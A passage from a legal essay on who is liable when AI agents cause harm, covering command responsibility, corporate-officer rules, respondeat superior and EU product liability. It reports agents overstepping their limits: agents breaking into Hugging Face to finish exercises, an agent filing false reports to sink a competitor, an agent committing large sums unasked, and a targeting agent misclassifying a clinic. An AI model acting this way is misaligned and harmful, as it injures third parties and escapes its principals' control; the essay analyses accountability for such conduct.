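Civilians can also be held responsible as superiors. The tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, partly for crimes that his employees committed during the genocide of 1994. Article 28(b) of the Rome Statute has a separate rule for superiors who are neither military commanders nor acting as such. It applies only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Proving this is harder than proving that they should have known. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's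 effective responsibility and control, so a factory director is not responsible for every crime that employees commit outside work.

The difference could matter a lot when the principal is hidden. The officer behind the call sign in the clinic case might be a soldier, a spy or a contractor. If that officer acts as a military commander in practice, part (a) applies, whatever their job title. A company executive who supplies the software and has no part in operations would fall under part (b), if either part applies.

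### Why the doctrine seems to suit AI agents

Prosecutors have often used command responsibility when they could not prove that a leader took part in a crime. Anyone investigating an AI agent may face the same problem, because the surviving instructions can be harmless, or so general that they could have led to almost anything. MJ Rathbun's operator mostly told the agent to deal with replies itself. That gives a prosecutor almost no evidence of an order, but one who only had to show that someone in charge failed to act could point to the six days the operator left the agent running after the attack. The operator committed no war crime, but the doctrine was made for this kind of conduct.

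Command responsibility also helps because it does not depend on formal rank. People who run agents through brokers and fronts can give themselves any title, or none, so it is more useful to ask who could have changed the agent's instructions or switched it off.

The most thorough argument for applying command responsibility to machines comes from two international lawyers, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. They consider programs that choose and attack computer targets without further instruction. They argue that soldiers also make their own decisions, and are subordinates because they work within a system through which a commander plans, supervises and corrects what they do. An autonomous weapon works within the same system, except that the commander controls it by technical means. They conclude that the weapon is under effective control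 if the commander can restrict its targets and hours, watch it in real time and deactivate it.

They also translate the commander's duties into fairly specific measures. The commander should ensure that the weapon has been tested, carries a list of protected targets, has limits of time and place, and resists tampering. If it starts to go wrong, the commander should have it recoded or shut it down. A weapon inside a closed enemy network may be out of reach, so the commander may have to warn the enemy that it is there. Giving that warning is a better answer to Murphy's worry than assuming that the weapon can still be recalled.

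Buchan and Tsagourias accept that control weakens as autonomy grows. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility and could not communicate with its operators once it was inside. They also say that a weapon that carries out an order in an unexpected way is still a subordinate, but a "rogue" weapon, which pursues a goal outside the framework of command, is not.

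That line would be hard to draw for today's agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to solve their exercises, which could be described as carrying out the assignment badly or as departing from it. Under Buchan and Tsagourias's approach, a court would have to choose between these descriptions, and a superior would have an incentive to call an agent rogue whenever its methods were surprising.

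In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss Lavender and Gospel, systems that recommended targets to Israeli forces in Gaza. They want judges to extend command responsibility by treating such systems as "digital subordinates" and developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, each in charge of a different layer of the system. The idea is attractive when the chain of command is hidden, because it doesn't depend on finding one person at the top.

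Scharf and Bazzy's approach is difficult to reconcile with Čelebići. They infer command largely from influence over what the system recommends, but the appeals judges refused to accept substantial influence in place of control. A developer who trained a model on biased data may have affected hundreds of strikes without being able to stop any of them. Buchan and Tsagourias stay closer to existing law. They would treat a programmer outside the chain of command as a commander only in very exceptional cases, where the programmer shares control of the operation, and would exclude manufacturers and other developers.

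Some of the Gaza examples do not require command responsibility. Scharf and Bazzy describe a strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whom an experimental AI audio tool had helped locate. Officers reportedly approved the strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians. Anyone who approved it knowing that the expected toll was clearly excessive could be directly liable, so there would be no need to treat the audio tool as anyone's subordinate.

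### Whether a machine can be a subordinate and commit a crime

Spadaro rejects the analogy between soldiers and weapons, arguing that the relationship between superior and subordinate is one between people. An officer passes authority down to someone who can understand the law, refuse an unlawful order and face trial, and then has a duty to supervise that person. A machine can do none of these things. Several of the ICC's signs of control, such as promoting people, disciplining them or sharing their ideology, make no sense for a weapon. The others, such as the power to deploy and withdraw it, also apply to rifles and tanks, which nobody considers subordinates.

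This last comparison is a little unfair to Buchan and Tsagourias, since tanks don't choose their targets. But Spadaro's point is that a commander controls weapons as tools and soldiers as people who are themselves bound by the law, and a smarter weapon still has no legal duties.

She has another objection, which would be harder to avoid because it applies even if a court accepts that a machine can be a subordinate. A superior is liable for a subordinate's crime, and for most war crimes a prosecutor must prove a guilty mind (mens rea). The crime of attacking civilians, for example, requires an intentional attack on them. A machine has no guilty mind, so when it destroys a clinic, there may be no crime for the superior to have prevented.

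Buchan and Tsagourias offer two answers. One is that an autonomous weapon can have something like knowledge and intent, because it can register a circumstance and its programming can include the consequences of an attack. This seems weak, because a thermostat also registers a circumstance, and mens rea in criminal law is a ground for blame, which involves more than processing information.

They prefer the view that a subordinate's prohibited act is enough for command responsibility, whatever the subordinate's state of mind. In their example, a soldier who kills civilians while severely mentally ill may have a complete defence, but a commander who could have stopped the killing and did nothing is still responsible. They add that commanders must step in before a crime is complete, and often before anyone knows who is about to commit it, so the duty to act can't depend on proof of the offender's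 state of mind.

Spadaro replies that insanity is an exception for a being who would normally be capable of guilt, while a machine never is. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the example. Most people would condemn the commander because he watched a preventable killing, and it's not obvious why they should care whether the killer was ill or a machine. The example supports blaming the commander more strongly than it supports convicting him under Article 28, which refers to crimes committed by forces.

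Treating the machine as a subordinate matters less when a commander acts deliberately, because someone who launches a weapon knowing that it will kill civilians can be liable as a perpetrator, without any subordinate. It matters most for commanders who didn't know but should have, and they are the ones it is least comfortable to convict of a war crime.

### A crime of one's own, or a share in someone else's

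Much of this disagreement depends on what the superior is guilty of. Some hold that the superior shares responsibility for the subordinates' crimes, and others that the superior is guilty only of neglecting a duty to act. The Yugoslavia tribunal took the second view in its 2005 *Halilović* judgment. It held that a commander is responsible for failing to act and should not be treated as though he had committed the crime himself, although the gravity of the crimes affects how serious his failure was.

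The scholar Yoram Dinstein says command responsibility "is all about dereliction of duty". Amann quotes him in *In Bemba, Command Responsibility Doctrine Ordered to Stand Down* to criticise the ICC's 2018 acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a distant commander.

If the offence is the commander's own dereliction, it matters much less that the machine has no guilty mind. The commander had a duty to keep the force within the law and neglected it, and people died. Buchan and Tsagourias rely heavily on this reading. It is probably the best reply to Spadaro, because it blames commanders only for their own conduct.

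The wording of the Rome Statute weighs against this view, however. Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for crimes" committed by forces under their control, and according to a leading commentary cited by Spadaro, most judges and scholars take this to mean liability for the subordinate's crime. Even in *Halilović*, the duty was to prevent and punish crimes by subordinates. A prosecutor would still have to persuade the court that a machine's act can count as such a crime.

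### Changing the rule, or keeping to the human crew

States could settle the matter by changing the law. Spadaro mentions proposals to amend the Rome Statute, conclude a new treaty, or revise army manuals and military penal codes until customary law changes to match. In the United States, Jenks and Roff argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* (2022) that the present theory of command responsibility "will need to shift".

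Scharf and Bazzy would leave the change to judges. That would be quicker, but the Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy. Lawyers could argue that this restriction applies only to the definitions of crimes, not to the rules on who is liable for them. But a defendant facing up to thirty years in prison would still have a fair complaint if he first learned at trial that a drone counted as his subordinate.

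Spadaro doubts that any amendment is necessary or useful. She thinks a rule that applied without a guilty human subordinate would make anyone nominally in control liable for negligence, contrary to the principle of no punishment without fault. That objection goes too far if the rule still required proof that the person should have known and could have acted, because negligence is a form of fault. Her objection is stronger as an argument about how the offence is labelled. Carelessly failing to test a weapon is serious, but it is a different wrong from letting soldiers murder prisoners, and a separate offence with lower penalties would fit it better.

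Her own solution is to keep the doctrine as it is and apply it to the people around the machine. The operators who launch an autonomous weapon and the programmers who adjust it are humans with superiors. This approach will cover many real weapons. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose a system called Bullfrog, which, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Marines will still set up the system and decide when to use it, and officers will still supervise them.

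Under Spadaro's approach, superiors must ensure that operators are trained in how the system works, how it fails and how to turn it off. They must understand it well enough themselves to judge whether it can be used lawfully. They must also set limits on where and when it operates, and collect reports on its attacks. After a failure, they may have to stop using the system until it is fixed.

But she acknowledges that her approach leaves much of the gap open. If the weapon's autonomy prevents the operator from forming the necessary intent, the operator has committed no crime and neither has the operator's superior. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) similarly notes that accidents involving no human intent or knowledge fall outside the definitions of war crimes.

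It is easier to hold a commander responsible for a repeated failure than for a first one. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the American law professor Chris Jenks imagines a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. The commander learns of both errors and sends both aircraft out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. Jenks considers the commander liable once the commander knew or should have known that these strikes would happen and could have stopped them. Spadaro also thinks that a first malfunction puts everyone on notice.

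Notice may not be enough at the ICC, though. Its appeals judges have interpreted the usual mental element as requiring virtual certainty that the result will follow, and misidentifying one school does not make it virtually certain that a drone will misidentify another. An operator who takes a bad risk with a faulty drone may therefore have committed no crime under the statute, and if so, the court could not convict the superior either under Spadaro's version of the doctrine. The outcome could differ in a national court that applies the offences under Protocol I, some of which cover recklessness.

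Jenks also raises what another lawyer, Geoffrey Corn, calls procurement accountability. People who tested a weapon would be criminally liable if they should have known that it might mistake schools for command posts and could have limited that risk. This has the merit of blaming those who had the time and expertise to find the fault. Jenks accepts that nobody is criminally liable if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the fault, just as when humans make honest mistakes in war.

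### What it would mean to punish a machine

The duty to punish makes it hard to treat machines as subordinates. Spadaro argues that effective control includes the ability to prevent or punish, and since nobody can punish a machine or hand it over for prosecution, the required superior-subordinate relationship can't exist.

Buchan and Tsagourias answer that Article 28 uses the word "repress", which ICC judges have defined with verbs such as "subdue", "restrain" and "keep or hold back". A commander can repress a machine in this sense by correcting the defect or taking the weapon out of service. Spadaro says that reprogramming or deactivation hardly serves any of the usual purposes of punishment, including retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation. She is right about retribution and deterrence, but switching off a weapon does incapacitate it.

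Scharf and Bazzy apply the duty to discipline to humans instead of the machine. The machine's superior must train and monitor it, but any sanction falls on the people who designed, bought or used it badly, after investigators have studied the system's records. This is sensible, but it also makes the machine seem less like a subordinate and more like a tool, because other people always answer for its misconduct.

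Shutting down a software agent can also conflict with investigating it, because deleting a misbehaving agent may destroy the only copy of its instructions and logs. The duty that replaces punishment would therefore have to include preserving those records. A principal who wants to stay hidden has a strong reason to delete them and claim it was a safety measure. Stopping a single copy of an agent may also leave others running.

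### How people distribute blame

In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025) compare the legal theory with psychological evidence and find some support for treating a machine as a subordinate. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their bomb-disposal robots names and battlefield promotions, and mourned them when they were destroyed. In a study by Markus Kneer and Markus Christen, people in Japan, Germany and the United States were quite willing to blame an autonomous weapon for a war crime. The Japanese participants held a commander equally responsible whether he sent a human pilot or an autonomous system, while the Germans and Americans held him more responsible for sending the machine.

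The same study also gives the doctrine less support, because participants considered the commander of an autonomous weapon less responsible than they would have considered a human pilot who did the same thing. Some of the pilot's blame therefore did not pass to anyone. Oimann and Salatino also cite experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions. Researchers often measure it by asking people to estimate the time between an act and its effect, which seems shorter to people who feel that they caused the effect. In hierarchies, both those who give orders and those who carry them out show a weaker sense of agency.

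Oimann and Salatino conclude that the doctrine has a sound theoretical basis, and that its serious practical concerns call for caution but do not rule it out. That seems right, because a commander's feelings are poor evidence of the commander's obligations. Officers in ordinary armies apparently feel less responsible than they should, and courts convict them anyway. The experiments are more useful as a warning about deterrence. If giving orders through a hierarchy already weakens people's sense of having caused an outcome, the threat of a trial may have less effect on a distant officer than lawyers hope.

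### The clinic strike under Article 28

On Spadaro's reading, a prosecutor in the clinic case would first ask whether the local commander who launched the drone committed a crime. Nobody mentioned a clinic, and the agent had labelled the building a supply point, so there is no sign of an intentional attack on a medical site. If neither the local commander nor anyone else under the office's control committed a crime, the officer abroad is not liable under Article 28.

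On Buchan and Tsagourias's reading, the strike alone could be enough for command responsibility, and the agent would be the subordinate of whoever could direct and stop it. The officer abroad set its task and may have been able to add a list of medical sites or confine it to a smaller area. The local commander had less say over targets but could recall the drone for part of the flight. Both might be liable if they should have known that the agent was likely to misclassify buildings. Neither would be liable in the variation where the office had tested the system carefully and the clinic had moved in that morning.

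So the officer's guilt could depend on a disputed point of legal theory, which is unsatisfactory for the families and the officer. The office's conduct after the strike may be easier to assess. If the office learned that the drone had hit a clinic and sent it out again unchanged, its conduct would look much worse on either reading, though Spadaro's reading would still require a guilty subordinate. The foreign state can't be a defendant because the ICC tries only natural persons.

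### Executives who should have prevented an offence

Command responsibility covers international crimes, which at the ICC are genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Neither the broker case nor the break-in at Hugging Face involved any of these. Ordinary criminal law has no general rule that makes people guilty for failing to control others, but the responsible corporate officer rule in American federal law closely resembles command responsibility.

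The Supreme Court established the responsible corporate officer doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were adulterated or misbranded. A jury convicted him of a misdemeanour under the federal food and drug statute, although no evidence showed that he knew about the shipments. The Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that Congress had placed the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Justice Murphy, who also dissented in Yamashita's case three years later, dissented because he saw no evidence of personal guilt.

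In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and they found contamination again after the authorities wrote to Park about it. Park said that he had passed the matter to staff he trusted. The Court held him responsible because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. It allowed a defence for an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation, much as command responsibility is limited to measures within the commander's power. Park was fined $250, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

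An advantage of the corporate rule for AI is that it doesn't require a guilty subordinate. Park's offence was that his company held food in conditions that let it become contaminated, and no employee had to intend anything. If a statute created a similar offence for the conduct of AI agents, an agent's lack of mens rea wouldn't matter. The low penalties also make it easier to accept convictions without proof of intent or knowledge, which would be hard to defend for a war crime.

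The rule is limited because it depends on such a statute. Courts have applied it mainly to laws on food, drugs and the environment, where the offence requires little or no proof of a guilty mind. Fraud normally requires intent, so under current law the rule would probably not reach anyone in the broker case, even though the agent filed a batch of false reports.

A legislature could make it an offence to run agents for customers without reasonable checks against fake accounts. The obvious defendant would be the head of the small firm that rented out the agent, who had the authority to require those checks and is probably named in a company register. Neither the broker nor the anonymous client who started the scheme had authority over the firm's systems. The offence would give the firm's head a good reason to ask future customers who they are and what they want done. But the competitor that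 lost several days of sales would receive nothing from a conviction, because a criminal fine normally goes to the state.

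## Respondeat superior: making the principal pay without proving fault

If the competitor in the broker case sued to recover its lost sales, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the superior answer") would be an attractive doctrine. A victim who can show that an employee committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or defamation) at work needs no evidence of what the employer knew or intended. That helps when the instructions were vague and nobody saved them.

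### Agents, employees and frolics

American courts often take their definitions from Restatements, which are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and subject to the other's control.

Paying for someone's work, or hoping to gain from it, is not enough to make a person liable for it. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter, describes a libel case that shows this. A woman sued over an email, published on a website, which alleged that she owned paintings looted in the Second World War. A commercial sponsor had given the website's operator $8,000. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable, because it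 had no right to control what the operator published. A client who pays a broker for a result may be in much the same position.

An agent is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, "the manner and means" of the work, so an employer who never checks on the staff is still an employer. Unpaid workers can also be employees. Someone hired to produce a result by their own methods is usually an independent contractor, and the person who hired them is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, a rule that vLex's *Respondeat Superior* (2011) quotes from an Arizona case. For example, if a roofer driving to a job hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the roofer but not the homeowner.

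The employee must also have committed the tort within the scope of employment. This covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee pursues with no intent to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers traditionally call a small departure a detour and a large one a frolic, after an English judge's remark in 1834 about a servant "on a frolic of his own". The employer will probably pay if a delivery driver crashes two streets off the route while looking for lunch, but probably not if the driver has taken the van to the seaside for the weekend.

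An employee who disobeys orders isn't necessarily on a frolic. Under the Arizona cases that vLex collects, an act can further the employer's business even if the employer expressly forbade it. This makes respondeat superior easier to apply to the July intrusion than command responsibility, which would have given OpenAI an incentive to call its agents rogue. Human employees who broke into another company's systems to finish an assigned exercise would have been acting for their employer's purposes, even if foolishly, and a court could well hold the employer liable.

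### Renting an agent through intermediaries

People who want to stay hidden seldom employ anyone directly. If a court treats each person in a chain as an independent contractor of the one above, vicarious liability (liability for someone else's tort) stops at the lowest firm that controlled how the work was done. Intermediaries can therefore protect a client from vicarious liability even when the client's identity is known.

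The Restatement's rule on subagents partly solves this problem. If an agent has authority to appoint someone else to do part of the job, that person also becomes an agent of the original principal. But the principal is liable without fault only for employees, so the victim must still show that the principal had a right to control the manner and means of the work. A client can avoid having that right by asking for a result and leaving the method to others.

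When one firm lends a worker to another and the worker injures somebody, courts use the borrowed-servant rule to decide which firm was the employer at the time. In California, a lender that gives up all right of control over the worker's activities passes liability to the borrower, according to Justia's *CACI No. 3706. Special Employment*. *Agency* (2023), from the North Carolina Pattern Jury Instructions, treats renting out a machine with its operator as a sign that the operator still works for the lender, especially if the machine is valuable.

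A rented AI agent is like a machine and its operator combined. The firm that rents it out usually keeps the power to update it, restrict it or switch it off, while the customer types a request, so the firm seems the more likely employer. But this is uncertain. Judge Benjamin Cardozo complained in 1921 that the subject was "beset with distinctions so delicate that chaos is the consequence", and Arizona's Supreme Court repeated his remark in 2010 in *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc* (Justia).

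The *Tarron* case suggests that a clause stating that the customer directs everything the agent does, which rental firms will be tempted to use, has limited value. Two borrowed workers had negligently injured a man. The contract between the firms gave the borrower no control over how they worked, but in practice the borrower did control them. The trial judge relied on the contract alone, but the state's Supreme Court held that it was not conclusive, as the law firm JSH explains in *Contract between general employer and special employer does not conclusively establish control*. A court could similarly consider who was actually able to change an AI agent's instructions.

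### Hidden principals in contract and in tort

Merchants have long bought goods through agents who conceal whom they represent, and contract law deals with this fairly well. A principal is undisclosed if the seller doesn't know that the buyer is acting for anyone. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains that the agent is then liable as if the agent had made the contract personally. If the seller knows there is a principal but not who it is, the agent is usually bound as well. An unpaid seller can therefore usually sue the person she dealt with. If she finds the hidden principal, it can't use secret limits on the agent's authority to escape liability.

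These rules help tort victims less because they usually made no bargain with anyone. The Restatement does make an undisclosed principal liable to someone induced by an agent's unauthorised conduct to act to their own detriment, provided the principal had notice of the conduct and took no reasonable steps to correct the mistake. In the broker case, the marketplace might fit that description because it acted on the false reports, but the competitor would not because it didn't rely on anything.

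Apparent authority, another common way to hold a principal liable, is also unpromising. It requires that something the principal said or did led the third party to believe the agent was authorised. DeMott describes a company that let a man use an email address with its domain name. He used it to order railcars as scrap, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The court decided that the address did not show he had authority to buy railcars for the company. A principal who has shown the victim nothing is even less likely to be liable on this basis.

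An employer's liability in tort doesn't depend on whether the victim has heard of the employer, so concealment is no defence to respondeat superior. When a hidden employer's agent is human, the victim can still sue the agent, who is liable for their own torts. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued, so the victim has no defendant until they find a person or company further up the chain of command.

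### Why the principal should pay

A business that uses an agent keeps the profit from the agent's work, while other people suffer some of the harm. Making the business pay for that harm gives it a reason to choose its agents carefully, limit their powers and use fewer of them where the risk is high. Negligence law gives a weaker incentive because the victim must identify a precaution the business should have taken and prove that it didn't take it. When the chain of command is hidden, outsiders will seldom know enough to do that.

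Businesses can also insure against this liability. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) mentions an AI liability policy for small businesses that an insurer introduced in March 2026. The legal scholar Anat Lior, who defended the analogy between AI systems and employees in a 2020 article, has more recently argued that insurance can spread the risk while tort law shapes incentives. Insurers could charge lower premiums to operators who keep logs and require approval for risky steps. But operators who conceal their identity from victims may also conceal it from insurers.

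Fairness between businesses supports the same conclusion. If a firm must pay when its clerk sends defamatory letters, but not when its software does, it has a reason to use software instead for the work most likely to injure people. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one, and Kolt quotes them in *Governing AI Agents* (2026).

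Kolt also shows that agency law could encourage operators to supervise less if courts applied it naively. A principal's liability depends on control, so operators could reduce their liability by giving their agents more autonomy. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The ability to prevent harm is a sensible ground for liability, but resources are a weaker one because wealth alone doesn't make a company responsible. In a hidden chain, however, the company with resources may also be the only one the victim can find.

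### The agent that cannot commit a tort

Respondeat superior passes an employee's liability on to the employer. An employer doesn't pay for a crash that the driver could not have avoided, because the driver committed no tort. If an AI agent can't owe or breach a duty, it can't commit a tort, and there is no liability to pass on. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, calls the agency relationship "actively unhelpful" here because it presumes that the AI system bears some underlying responsibility. Spadaro makes a similar argument against treating weapons as subordinates.

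Current agency law supports the objection. DeMott explains that only a person, including a company or a government, can be a principal or an agent. In her view, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. American legislation on electronic transactions uses the phrase "electronic agent", but the official commentary to one of the main acts describes such an agent as a tool. She therefore argues that when a program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user can't escape responsibility by comparing it to an employee on a frolic.

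This view makes it easier to hold users to contracts than to hold them liable in tort. A company whose ordering software buys too much will find it hard to disown the purchase. But people are not automatically liable for every injury their tools cause. A driver, for example, is not normally liable for an accident caused by a brake failure that no inspection could have found. Calling the agent a tool therefore removes the frolic defence, but it also removes the main benefit of respondeat superior, which is liability without fault.

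Ayres and Balkin accept that AI agents have no intentions and propose to judge their conduct by objective standards. A court would compare the agent's conduct with a reasonable person's, or presume that its foreseeable results were intended, and would hold the people and organisations behind the agent to account. This works well for negligence, where courts already apply an objective standard. A driver can be negligent without having thought about the risk, so the same reasoning extends easily to a delivery robot that drives too fast.

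The proposal is harder for a court to apply to torts that require dishonesty. Fraud normally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A court would have to treat the software as having known, which is a fiction, though perhaps a tolerable one if the only consequence is that a company pays. That fiction would be much harder to accept in a criminal trial, and intent under the US computer-crime statute raises separate problems.

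Victims can also avoid the difficulty by suing the principal for its own negligence. Kolt notes that the Restatement makes a principal liable for harm caused by carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Open Casebook gives the example of an employer who hires a pizza driver knowing that he likes to drive blindfolded. If an operator uses an AI agent it knows to be reckless, the same kind of claim doesn't depend on whether software can commit torts.

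The drawback is that the victim must still prove fault, including that the harm was foreseeable. Operators will say that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. According to Yao, Lior answers that courts should define the risk broadly, because alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if the particular failure is not. This is persuasive for an agent that publishes unreviewed text about named people. It is less persuasive if the risk is defined as "something might go wrong", because every operator could foresee that, and negligence liability would in effect become strict liability.

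### Whose agent was it?

Even if a court accepts that an AI agent can be like an employee, it still has to decide who the employer is. One company trains the model and shapes its general behaviour, another may host it, a developer builds the agent software around it, and a user or operator supplies the goal. Each has only part of the control over the manner and means of the agent's work. OpenAI held all these roles in the July intrusion, so the employer in that case is unusually easy to identify.

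In a June 2026 paper, Yao tries to sort such cases by how the human's plan relates to the agent's steps. In pure tool use, the human directs each step, as with a text editor, and ordinary rules on defective products apply. In joint planning, either the human sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the agent recommends something and the human carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that no human gave it.

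Yao would have courts use the logs to classify the harmful step. They would check whether a human had set an overall goal and whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connected that goal to the harm. They would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether it was risky enough to require confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders. A harmful step that served the assigned goal falls under joint planning even if nobody authorised it.

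In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, because the man chose the goal and the agent chose the means. Liability would then fall mainly on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, although the man could share it if he had knowingly granted blanket authority to pay.

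Yao treats autonomous drift as a frolic, which ends the user's liability and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design. DeMott's objection applies here, and she seems right about existing law. An employee on a frolic is pursuing a private purpose and is personally liable for the harm. Software has no private purpose and can't be held liable, so if the user is excused, the victim can recover only by finding a developer whose product a court will call defective.

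The comparison with contractors has a similar weakness when the user is hidden. It shifts liability from the person who set the goal to the builder of the tool, so an operator who gives an agent a broad goal and stops watching could be better off than one who supervises it. Yao would reduce the problem by counting knowingly granted autonomy and ignored warnings against the user, and by letting courts draw adverse conclusions against whoever controlled the logging and kept poor records. The rule on records is useful against a company that is in court, but not against an anonymous operator who kept the only logs at home.

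Some scholars would rely less on agency law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly resembles ordinary products and that tort law needs only limited changes. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American courts generally impose liability however careful the maker was. Herbosch also argues that uncertain causation isn't new, since courts already face it when they can't tell whether better medical treatment would have saved a patient.

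In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and don't think it should apply directly to software. They suggest using APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests services from another, to limit what agents can do. A marketplace that capped complaints from new accounts could have stopped the agent in the broker case without knowing who had sent it. This kind of prevention is especially valuable when the principal is hidden, but it doesn't compensate people for losses they have already suffered.

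### What legislators have changed

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the privacy organisation EPIC. The defendant may still present other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

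AB 316 creates no new liability, so a plaintiff must still prove a tort, and it doesn't make users responsible for everything their agents do. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with the argument the bill forbids. As an example of an attempt, it cited Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

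The European Union has gone further, but mainly against manufacturers. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December in May. Software now counts as a product, and according to DataGuidance's *EU*, a recital treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

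Several of its provisions could have been written with opaque chains in mind:

- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, against a company that handles warehousing and dispatch.
- If the victim can't identify any such company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Some online platforms have the same duty.
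- A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the defendant may rebut this.
- The court can also presume a defect, or the causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely.
- The three-year period for suing starts only when the victim knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. There is a separate limit of ten years.

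But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The competitor in the broker case is a company that lost sales, so it can't claim under the directive. A person whose reputation was damaged could claim only if the episode had made them ill.

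The directive also exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer, but only if they then supply it or put it into service in the course of business. The directive therefore probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who rewrites an agent's instructions at home. Victims in these cases would have to rely on national tort law, which the directive leaves in place.

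### The broker case, step by step

The competitor would first have to show that a tort was committed. The closest is probably injurious falsehood, which covers false statements that damage someone's business. American courts generally require that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. An employee who invented safety complaints would clearly meet that test. If an AI agent invented them, the court would have to adopt something like Ayres and Balkin's approach and attribute knowledge to the agent, or find that a human was at fault. A negligence claim against the firm would not require attributing knowledge to the agent, but courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

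If the court accepts the tort, the small firm that rented out the agent is the most likely employer, because it could restrict or stop the agent and the broker could not. The false reports were within the scope of the job because they were a dishonest way of carrying out the assignment, which was to get the listing removed. Taking down the whole shop went beyond that assignment but served the same purpose. The result would be similar under Yao's test, because the steps connect to the goal, and the firm would be liable as a deployer that had set no limits.

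The broker is harder to hold liable, because brokers who buy a service from an independent firm are generally not responsible for how the firm provides it. This broker could still be liable for its own conduct if it knew how the firm's agents tended to get listings removed.

The client is the best protected party, even when identified, because asking a broker for a result doesn't make the client anybody's employer. Respondeat superior therefore fails against the client, who wanted the harm most, unless the competitor can prove that the client authorised the lies or approved them afterwards. The phrase "get it removed" doesn't settle that.

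If nobody ever names the client, the competitor can recover only from whoever else it can find. At first it can find no one, though the marketplace's account records might lead it to the firm. The firm, if solvent, could then pay and try to recover the money from the broker, who cannot name the client. Payment from the firm may be enough for the competitor.

### MJ Rathbun and the missing defendant

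The agency question is easier in the MJ Rathbun case because there is no broker. The operator set the task and could have switched the agent off at any time. The right to control is enough, so the operator remained in charge even after telling the agent to handle replies itself. It doesn't matter that this was a hobby, since the Restatement's definition includes unpaid work.

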